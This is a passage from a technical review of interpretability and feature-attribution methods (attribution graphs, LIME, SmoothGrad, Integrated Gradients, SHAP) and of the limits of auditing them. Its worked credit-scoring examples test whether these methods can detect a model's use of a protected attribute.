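M has only one pair of directions, but Qwen 3 14B has more, and its second and third pairs gave related words such as "coast" and "ship". Golden also followed the directions through the layers and found recognisable words only in the later ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the word "only" emerged as a candidate at layer 19.

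Golden's steering experiment is harder to assess. It takes the detached Jacobian for the phrase "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer, applies it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixes the result into the model's internal state. In one of three pilot examples, a model completing a sentence about a trip to Arizona wrote about hiking a trail called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge". Golden treats such results as validation that the matrices capture meaning, but the trivial matrix would also add some multiple of the Golden Gate state to the new prompt, so these examples don't show which explanation is right.

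The frozen construction adds a connection to the model's own weights, which an M built from the input and output alone would lack. One rule produces the matrices for every prompt and reproduces the output of each layer and of each attention block and MLP within it. The division of the output among tokens follows the attention weights that the model used.

The model doesn't determine which terms to freeze. In Llama 3, the MLP multiplies a gate by a second quantity, giving Swish(p) × q. With p = 2 and q = 3, the result is 5.28. Golden freezes the gate at 1.76, which leaves 1.76 × q and attributes the whole result to q. Freezing q and the sigmoid inside the gate instead leaves 2.64 × p and attributes the whole result to p. Both formulas are exact at this point. If p carried information about a protected attribute, the first formula would attribute none of the result to p, even though setting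 p to zero would reduce the result to zero.

Choosing between these formulas requires changing something inside the model and comparing the result with each formula's prediction. Measurements of the original output cannot distinguish them.

### Local replacement models and attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran such tests. They first rewrote the model in units that people can often interpret, because the individual numbers in an embedding seldom mean anything.

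To do this, they trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. It computes a long list of features from the residual stream. Each feature is a weighted sum that becomes zero if it falls below a threshold. Training pushes the transcoder to reproduce the MLPs' outputs while keeping nearly all features at zero on each token. In the "cross-layer" design that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, a feature computed at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. People then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

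The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a surrogate called the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the surrogate's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a surrogate that disagrees with the original on half of such prompts can't replace it in an audit.

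Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this model adds back the transcoder's reconstruction error, which restores the original MLP outputs. The model also fixes the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt. Its output then exactly matches the original model's.

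This match is no more informative than Golden's. The error terms are defined as whatever the transcoder's output is missing, so even a transcoder with every feature at zero would produce a perfect match, with the error terms supplying everything. The important quantity is how much of the computation runs through the features. It is usually measured by the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the fraction of influence from the prompt to the predicted token that passes through no error term.

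For one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. So even in the better graph, more than a third of the influence passed through terms that nobody can interpret. Progress since then looks gradual. The design in *Cross-Layer TopK* had the best average score of four designs over 100 prompts, but beat its per-layer counterpart by only 0.04.

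With the error terms in place and attention frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

edge = activation of the source feature × weight between the two features

The weight from one feature to a later one is the sum of the effects along every linear path between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a later feature is 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature. The contributions to a feature add up to its value before the threshold. An attribution graph is the network of these contributions, from the tokens through the features and error terms to the predicted token.

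One of their graphs explains how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed into features that promote the word's first letter, and these feed into features that promote "DAG". A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

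Other researchers have extended the method beyond text. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, built graphs for Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text, using a separate transcoder for each layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same for transformers that generate images. It combines the biases and other constants into a single number and leaves that number out of the graph, much as gradient times input leaves out the intercept. The contributions therefore add up to a feature's value minus that number.

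### Testing the graphs by changing features

Ameisen and colleagues tested the predictions of attribution graphs by switching features off in the original model. For pairs of features, they compared the graph's measure of the first feature's influence on the second with the actual effect of switching the first off. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.72. The graph's measure of a feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of switching that feature off better than its activation or its direct edges alone.

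One such test used the prompt "36+59=", for which the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that computes the final digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the final digit changed, as one would expect if separate paths compute the two digits. The trivial matrix could not have predicted this result, because it contains no information about the steps between the input and the output.

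A broader test was less favourable. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. The errors were much larger in the size of the effects than in their direction, and the researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. This would fit the simple case above, where the frozen version doubles its output and the real one doesn't change.

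These results support using a graph to form hypotheses about which features matter, but not reading an edge as an accurate measure of effect, particularly across many layers. The successful case studies also used fairly coarse interventions. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, by large amounts, and chose the range of layers that gave the strongest effect.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran a more controlled version on open Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a later word, "accountant". The graphs contained features for the later word. Setting these features to zero made the correct article less likely in sentences that needed "an". Multiplying them by five helped models that had failed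 on such sentences, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not.

The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", which is the more common article. When Hanna and Ameisen kept all other features fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly, the effects were much weaker. Most of the influence therefore passed through intermediate features, and a list of direct contributions to the output would have left it out.

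### What frozen attention leaves out

The most serious limit of these methods is that their graphs show what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues report that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier appearance of "Sally", which is true but leaves out the important step, that attention went to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Another example is a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature on the token after "(B)", but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year.

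The same gap could hide discrimination. Suppose a model assesses a written loan application, and one attention step reads three tokens: income, with a value of 1, debt, with a value of −1, and the word for the applicant's group, with a value of 0. For an applicant from one group, the attention weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the result is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Replacing the group word with another group's changes the weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the result falls to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

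The group word changed a favourable result into an unfavourable one by increasing the model's attention to debt. Its contribution in the frozen formula is 0.2 × 0 = 0 for both applicants, so an auditor who looked only for a contribution from the protected attribute would find none. Running the model on both versions of the application would reveal the difference without any linear formula.

The intervention tests have the same limitation, because Ameisen and colleagues also held the attention weights at their original values in their perturbation experiments. A high score is therefore little evidence about effects that depend on changes in attention.

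Explaining the attention weights themselves is harder because an attention score multiplies two lists of numbers, so each contribution to it comes from a pair of features, one at each position. With a hundred active features at each position, a single score involves 10,000 pairs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to explain attention through these pairs and add the results to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a small number of interpretable directions in the queries and keys, which produce a high score when they line up. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a team at Fudan University has added a separate type of node for attention, and users can now generate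 graphs with these nodes for Qwen3-1.7B.

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training two models with a penalty on each attention connection between tokens. The larger model, OLMo-7B, then used only 0.44% of its possible connections, while its target for prediction error rose slightly, from 2.25 to 2.29. In the tasks they studied, the parts of the model responsible for a behaviour included up to four times fewer attention heads (the attention units within a layer) and up to 100 times fewer connections. Like constraining a ReLU network's weights, this approach can help only a lender that is still choosing a model.

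### Explaining a concept instead of the next token

An attribution graph normally explains why the model predicted a particular token. But a model can also detect something in a prompt that its output doesn't mention. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may continue the report with the harmless word "removed", and a graph for that word does not directly explain how the model detected the toxicity.

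They therefore built graphs that explain a probe, a simple linear classifier trained to detect a concept from the model's internal state. To test whether these graphs describe a different computation from next-token graphs, they removed the features that appeared in only one of the two. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Removing those found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time and left the toxicity score almost unchanged at 101.8.

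The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the concept's own features also changed the token in 25% of cases. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, removing those features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

If protected attributes behave like toxicity, an auditor could find strong evidence that a model has inferred an applicant's sex or race and still not know whether this affected the decision. Conversely, an auditor who looked only at a graph for the decision might miss that the model had inferred the attribute. The auditor would need to remove the features for the attribute and see whether the decision changes, while letting the attention weights change too.

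## Attribution methods that average or fit over a neighbourhood

The gradient gives applicant A's protected attribute a coefficient of 0, although changing that attribute would turn A's approval into a refusal. The gradient is computed at a single point, but four widely used methods also evaluate the network at other inputs. LIME and SHAP change the input's features, SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path. The results of all four depend on which other inputs are chosen, and in the credit network this choice determines whether the protected attribute appears to matter.

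### Fitting a line to altered inputs

LIME starts by describing the input as a list of ones and zeros that a person can read. For a text, each entry records whether a word is present. For an image, it records whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. LIME makes its altered copies by switching off random selections of entries, then looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

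Here f is the network, z is an altered input and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original input grows, and the width σ controls how quickly. Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K nonzero coefficients, so their algorithm first selects K features and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

With tabular data, an auditor can vary the feature values directly. Suppose the auditor holds A's income at 1 and tries the protected attribute at 0, 0.5 and 1. The network's scores are 1, 1 and −0.5. With σ = 1, the three weights are 1, 0.78 and 0.37, and the best-fitting line has a slope of −1.21. With σ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.02, and the slope is only −0.29. The network is the same, but the second setting makes the attribute look about a quarter as important.

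No applicant has an attribute value of 0.5. If the auditor tries only 0 and 1, the fitted line passes through both points and its slope is −1.5 for any σ. This is the actual change in A's score between them, so the values the auditor tries matter more here than the weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is strongly nonlinear even near the input. They suggest measuring and reporting how well the explanation fits the model's scores on the altered copies. This would help with the three-point example, where no straight line passes through all the scores.

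### Averaging gradients over noise

In deep networks, gradients can vary erratically between almost identical inputs. SmoothGrad reduces this by adding random noise ε to the input many times and averaging the gradients:

SmoothGrad for feature i = average of ∂f(x + ε)/∂xi, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is the average of the original model's outputs around it.

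For applicant A, the slope with respect to the protected attribute is −3 when the noise lifts the attribute above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With σ = 0.5, this happens in about 16% of samples, so SmoothGrad gives −0.48. With σ = 0.25, it happens in about 2%, and SmoothGrad gives −0.07. For applicant B, who is on the other side of the threshold, SmoothGrad gives −2.52 with σ = 0.5 and −2.93 with σ = 0.25.

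SmoothGrad therefore detects an effect that A's gradient misses, but the size it reports depends on the noise. Very wide noise pushes the attribute above 0.5 in about half the samples, which gives −1.5 for both applicants. This matches the real difference between their scores only by coincidence. If the threshold were 0.8, very wide noise would still give −1.5, but the real difference would be only 0.6. Wide noise also makes half of the sampled incomes negative, which cuts the income coefficient from 1 to about 0.5.

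A common variant averages the absolute values of the gradients. For A it gives +0.48 instead of −0.48, so an auditor can't tell whether the attribute raises or lowers the score. Sarpong and Commey point out that this version isn't the gradient of any blurred model.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients compares the input x with a reference input x′. It moves from one to the other in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

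attribution of feature i = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂f/∂xi at x′ + t(x − x′) dt, for t from 0 to 1

The attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′), because the accumulated slope along a path equals the total change in f. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the advantage with the function 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply and then levels off. At x = 1 its gradient is only 0.034, but Integrated Gradients attributes to x the function's full rise of 0.993 from x = 0.

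The results for the credit network depend on the reference:

| Applicant | Reference (income, attribute) | Income | Protected attribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | (0, 1) | +1 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | (0, 0) | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | +1 | 0 | 1 |

For B and the reference (0, 0), the attribute rises from 0 to 1 along the path. The slope is 0 for the first half and −3 for the second, so the attribution is −1.5. When the reference belongs to the applicant's group, the attribute does not change along the path, so its attribution is zero. A lender could therefore report zero for every applicant by always choosing a reference from that applicant's group.

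An auditor can avoid this by using the same reference for everyone. With either reference in the table, the attribute's contribution is 1.5 lower for B than for A, which equals the difference between their scores. The result is the same for both references because income and the attribute contribute separately to the score. If they interact in the model, the difference in contributions can also depend on the reference.

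Integrated Gradients usually takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that one is enough for a ReLU network without biases when the reference is all zeros. Scaling every feature by the same positive number leaves such a network's activation pattern unchanged, so the gradient is constant along the path and Integrated Gradients equals gradient times input. This shortcut fails for the credit network because its second hidden unit has a bias of −0.5. For B, gradient times input assigns the attribute a score of −3, compared with −1.5 from Integrated Gradients.

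### Averaging over the order in which features arrive

SHAP treats features as if they joined the prediction one at a time. It measures how much the output changes when a feature joins, then averages this change over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and d is the number of features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

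where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S have joined before i in a random order.

With the reference (0, 0), SHAP sets absent features to 0. For B, adding the attribute lowers the score by 1.5 whether it is added before or after income. SHAP therefore assigns +1 to income and −1.5 to the attribute, the same values as Integrated Gradients.

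Integrated Gradients and SHAP can differ when features interact. Suppose another lender uses the formula score = ReLU(x − 0.5a), where x is income and a is the attribute. An applicant with x = 1 and a = 1 scores 0.5, but would score 1 with a = 0. With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes −0.5 to the attribute, while SHAP attributes −0.25. SHAP averages the attribute's effect over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding the attribute first has no effect, because income is still 0 and the score is already at its minimum. Adding it after income lowers the score by 0.5. For an auditor who wants to know how much the attribute lowered this applicant's score, −0.5 is the better answer.

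Another important choice in SHAP is how to define an absent feature. The interventional version replaces the feature with reference values, regardless of the values of the features that are present. The conditional version averages the model's output over people who share the values of the present features.

Suppose a lender's score equals the applicant's income x and doesn't use the protected attribute a. The two groups are equally large, and average income is 1 in the group with a = 0 and 0.6 in the other. An applicant from the first group has an income of 1, so their score is 0.2 above the average of 0.8. SHAP divides this difference between the two features. Interventional SHAP attributes all of it to income. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.1 to income and 0.1 to the protected attribute, because knowing the applicant's group raises the expected score from 0.8 to 1.

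The conditional result shows that group membership predicts the score, even though the model never receives it. An auditor looking for direct use would mistake this result for a violation. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data. The interventional version seems right for checking direct use, provided the auditor also examines proxies by other means.

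Computing exact Shapley values requires the network's output for every subset of the features, which means over a billion subsets for 30 features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, instead samples some of the subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. It follows the same procedure as LIME, but its weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values when the fit includes every subset.

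### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that these four methods and four others all fit a linear formula to the model. The methods differ in the neighbourhood (the distribution of altered inputs) and the loss (the error that the fit minimises). Some minimise the squared difference between the model's outputs and the formula's, while others, including SmoothGrad, minimise the squared difference between their gradients. The coefficients w that minimise the average of |∇f − w|² are the average gradient.

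The table shows their scheme applied to the credit network, with all zeros as the reference for methods that require one. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds normally distributed noise to the input, and occlusion measures the effect of removing a single feature.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the fit matches | Attribute, A | Attribute, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Almost no noise | Gradients | 0 | −3 |
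| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | Added noise | Gradients | −0.48 | −2.52 |
| C-LIME, σ = 0.5 | Added noise | Outputs | −0.48 | −2.52 |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled by almost 1 | Gradients | 0 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients | Input scaled by 0 to 1 | Gradients | 0 | −1.5 |
| LIME | Random features set to 0 | Outputs | 0 | −1.5 |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to 0 | Outputs | 0 | −1.5 |
| Occlusion | One feature set to 0 | Outputs | 0 | −1.5 |

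The first three rows give rates of change in the score per unit of the attribute. The other rows give amounts that compare the applicant with the reference. The two kinds of method differ even for a purely linear model, where the first returns the coefficient and the second returns the coefficient times the input. Han and colleagues confirmed this with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from national health data.

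This difference can reverse a ranking. For an applicant with an income of 2 and a = 1, the gradient ranks the protected attribute first (−3, against 1 for income), while Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) ranks income first (2, against −1.5 for the protected attribute). Both rankings are correct. One more unit of the protected attribute would change the score more than one more unit of income would, but this applicant's income contributed more in total.

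Han and colleagues argue that when a model is already as simple as the explanation, a method should at least recover that model. They therefore recommend methods that add noise for continuous features and methods that switch features off for binary ones. Switching features off can miss an effect in continuous data. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so comparing only these two values suggests that x has no effect. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values, such as the number of previous loans.

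Their recommendation for binary features can also miss the effect of a protected attribute coded as 0 or 1. Switching the attribute off sets it to 0, which changes nothing for A, whose value is already 0. Every method in the table that sets features to 0 therefore finds no effect for A. An auditor has to swap the attribute's value instead.

Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation can be accurate for every neighbourhood. They tested the practical effect on a neural network that predicts life expectancy, by changing the features that each method ranked least important and measuring how much the prediction moved. Setting those features to zero moved the prediction least for LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, while adding noise moved it least for the gradient and SmoothGrad. Such a test therefore favours methods that use the same kind of change,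 so a lender could choose the test that suits its preferred explanation.

### Attributions built from linear regions

These methods treat the network as a function to sample, whereas *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) builds attributions from the linear regions of a ReLU network. It starts with the simplest models, each of which outputs 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it. The user chooses the attribution each feature receives for every box, which amounts to choosing a measure, a way of assigning weight to parts of the input space. More complicated models are sums of these simple ones, so their attributions are sums as well.

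For a piecewise linear model, the result is

attribution of feature j = Σ over regions P of (weight of P) × (P's linear formula at P's centre of mass)

where both the weight and the centre of mass depend on the measure for feature j and on the input.

One natural choice fixes the feature at the applicant's value and averages over the other features. For an income of 1, with all values of a between 0 and 1 equally likely, two regions of the credit network each have a weight of 0.5, with centres at a = 0.25, where the score is 1, and a = 0.75, where the score is 0.25. The attribution of income is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. For the protected attribute, with incomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attribution is 0.5 for A and −1 for B, again a difference of 1.5.

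These numbers are average scores for people with a given feature value, so a single one is hard to interpret. A's attribute has an attribution of 0.5, but this doesn't mean that it raised the score by 0.5. A feature that the network ignores would receive the overall average score, 0.125. Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop two requirements that they consider too restrictive: that attributions add up and that unused features receive zero. This seems a poor choice for an audit of direct use, which needs unused features to receive zero.

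With other measures, the framework reproduces several methods based on averages, including partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies. The paper does not derive LIME, Integrated Gradients or SHAP from the framework. The formula uses every region with nonzero weight, which is impractical for a network with millions of regions, so for models with many inputs the paper's software estimates the averages by sampling.

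### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) made the first detailed measurements of disagreement between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most said two methods disagreed when they selected different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all said the raw sizes of attributions from different methods were not comparable.

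Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their data included records of 4,937 defendants with risk scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and of 1,000 German loan applicants, along with news articles and photographs. They ran the sampling methods until more samples made little difference, so random error is unlikely to explain much of what they found.

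Rank correlation measures how well two attribution methods agree on the order of features by importance, and it is negative when one ranking tends to reverse the other. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset of loan applicants, which had 20 features, than on COMPAS, which had 7. On news articles, LIME's correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4.

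For photographs, agreement between methods depended heavily on whether they scored large patches or single pixels. The correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP scores for patches was 0.90, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scores for pixels was 0.001.

On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The function-approximation view explains much of this pattern. The first pair reports rates and the second reports amounts, so part of the measured disagreement comes from comparing quantities with different meanings.

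People still have to choose between attribution methods that disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and gradient times input only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is especially risky in a fairness audit, because an auditor who expects no discrimination would tend to choose the explanation that shows none.

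Later studies found that attributions can vary even when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP throughout and found that models with matching predictions could have different attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that when features are correlated, retraining a model with a different random seed can change which feature SHAP ranks first. It found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

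Feature rankings can also be much more stable than the attribution values they are based on. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced a continuous feature's exact values with a few bins. The median rank correlation between explanations before and after binning stayed above 0.979, and the top three features never changed. But in some conditions, up to 94% of cases had a large change in a SHAP attribution while the predicted class stayed the same. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than binning the feature did. An auditor who reports how many points a protected attribute took off someone's score should therefore be more cautious than one who reports only the attribute's rank.

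Related methods can agree closely. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT on a model that detects brief awakenings in sleep recordings. GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many references, and DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference backwards through the network. Their rankings of the recording channels by overall importance had a correlation of 0.93, but the two methods agreed less within the channels to which both assigned little importance.

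### Different questions and what to report

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, and makes the amount of agreement adjustable. This might make explanations less confusing, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right. For applicant A, six of the eight methods in the table assign exactly zero to the protected attribute, although changing it would change the decision. These six agree because none of them accounts for the model's behaviour past the threshold at 0.5.

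*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) presents both the more common view that disagreement between explanations is a problem and the case for treating it as a useful source of diversity. It also warns that a dishonest developer can mislead auditors by choosing whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable. In the credit network, such a developer could choose among attributions of 0, −0.07, −0.48 and +1.5 for A's attribute, all correctly calculated.

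*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between comparable explanations to how they fill in absent features and how they divide the effects of interactions, then looks for regions of the input space where the explanations agree. In the example with ReLU(x − 0.5a), Integrated Gradients and SHAP would agree if the auditor compared only people with incomes above 0.5. In that region the unit is always on, so the model is linear and the order in which features are added makes no difference.

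Sarpong and Commey extend their point about reference inputs to other design choices. They argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only when the methods share their reference, path, treatment of absent features and distribution of altered inputs. Otherwise the methods are measuring different things. Before reporting a disagreement, a user should check that both methods explain the same output with the same features, compare their references and treatment of absent features, and measure the sampling error. A difference counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

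They also propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. It asks users to report:

- the model and the output being explained, how features are grouped and displayed, and the reference
- the treatment of absent features, the path or sampling design, the mathematical properties that the method satisfies, and the sampling error
- the results of checks on whether the attribution depends on what the model has learned, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses of the method in that setting

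This is a sensible minimum. A lender that had to state its reference could not present A's zero as a general finding, because a reader would see that it comes from comparing A with someone in the same group. But disclosure doesn't settle which reference an auditor should use, and a lender can complete the checklist and still choose a misleading one.

A natural reference for testing direct use of a protected attribute is the same applicant with the other attribute value. For A, this is (1, 1), with a score of −0.5. Only one feature differs, so Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP must both assign it the whole difference of +1.5. The auditor could get the same number by running the model on both inputs and subtracting the scores.

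## Theorems on what a local explanation can reveal

A regulator or a rejected applicant often cannot run the lender's model on a changed application and sees only the model's decisions and the explanations released with them. Several theorems establish limits on what anyone can learn from these decisions and explanations, and others identify the extra information that would make an explanation useful. Most of the negative results are about worst cases, so their importance depends on whether a real lender's model resembles the ones in the proofs.

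### Checking explanations from outside

A lender benefits from explanations that make its decisions look fair, and researchers have built models whose local explanations hide reliance on a protected attribute. Many researchers recommend explanation algorithms to meet legal duties to explain decisions, but Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that these algorithms do not work when the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests.

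In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculate how many cases an outside auditor would need in order to check a lender's explanations. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants, with the model's decision and the lender's explanation for each. Each explanation consists of a simple classifier and the region it covers. Its local loss is the share of applicants in that region for whom the classifier and the model disagree, and its local mass is the share of all applicants who fall in the region. The locality is the smallest local mass over all applicants.

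In the credit network, applicant A's formula covers everyone with a positive income and a = 0. If half of all applicants have a = 0, and 80% of those have positive incomes, the formula's local mass is 0.4. The local loss is 0 because the formula is exact. A region containing only A would also have a loss of 0, but its explanation would reveal nothing beyond A's own decision.

The auditor sets a limit γ on acceptable local loss and estimates the share of applicants whose explanations have a loss above γ. Checking an explanation requires other applicants from the same region. If a region covers one applicant in a million, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain nobody else from that region.

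Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg turn this into a lower bound. For any auditor and almost any distribution of applicants, there is a model with explanations of locality λ that gives the auditor at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate, as long as the number of applicants in the sample is at most

c0 / (ε × λ^(1 − c1ε))

Here c0 and c1 are constants. The auditor allows a small error in the limit γ and another in the estimated share, and ε is the larger of the two. When ε is small, the bound grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

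For the models used in the proof, an auditor cannot combine weak evidence from many regions, because fewer than m applicants from a region give no information about the quality of that region's explanation, where m is proportional to 1/ε. The exponent is slightly below 1 because a few regions will collect m applicants by chance long before the average region does.

They also give a procedure that works when regions are large enough. It splits the sample in two and uses the second half to test the explanations given to the first. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of applicants it needs is proportional to

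1/ε2² + 1/(λ γ² ε1²)

where ε1 is the error allowed in the limit and ε2 the error allowed in the share. This also grows as 1/λ, so locality largely determines how hard the audit is.

The two bounds are far apart in absolute terms. With a locality of one in a billion, a limit of 0.1 and allowed errors of 0.01, the proof guarantees that some model defeats the auditor at sample sizes up to about 70,000, while the procedure's guarantee requires roughly 10^15 applicants. The theorems therefore show how the difficulty grows as regions shrink, but a regulator can't use them to decide how many cases to collect.

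The framework covers gradients, LIME and Anchors. Anchors explains a decision by giving a box of inputs that nearly all receive the same decision. The framework leaves out SHAP because it is unclear which region a Shapley value describes.

### Three spheres and the cost of extra features

When the data has many features, an explanation may have to cover almost nobody to be accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this for data on three spheres with the same centre. The spheres have radii slightly below 1, exactly 1 and slightly above 1, and each holds a third of the data, spread evenly. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. Each explanation consists of a ball around an applicant and a linear classifier, which separates approvals from refusals with a flat boundary.

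With d features, every explanation for a person on the outer sphere has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1 − d). A large ball contains curved pieces of the spheres, which a flat boundary cannot separate well. The surfaces are nearly flat inside a small ball, but the ball covers only a small cap of each sphere. The cap's share of the surface shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each added feature.

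A loss of 1/6 is not a strict standard, since an explanation that predicted approval for everyone on all three spheres would be wrong only a third of the time. The table shows how many people an explanation can cover if its loss stays below 1/6:

| Features | Largest possible local mass | Expected number of people covered, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 12,346 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 51 |
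| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | 0.0009 |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | 0.00000001 |

This example shows only that extra features can shrink the regions drastically. The data are tailored to produce that result, because the spacing of the spheres depends on the number of features. Chu and colleagues' constrained network for coats and pullovers had 784 inputs, yet one formula covered nearly all its training images.

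For methods used in practice, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue from examples and do not measure locality. A SmoothGrad map of one photograph highlights the outlines in that photograph, so they expect the linear classifier it implies to fail on almost any other photograph. They consider Anchors useful and auditable for tables with few features. A lending model that uses six or seven features may therefore be much easier to audit than an image classifier.

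### When an explanation narrows down the model

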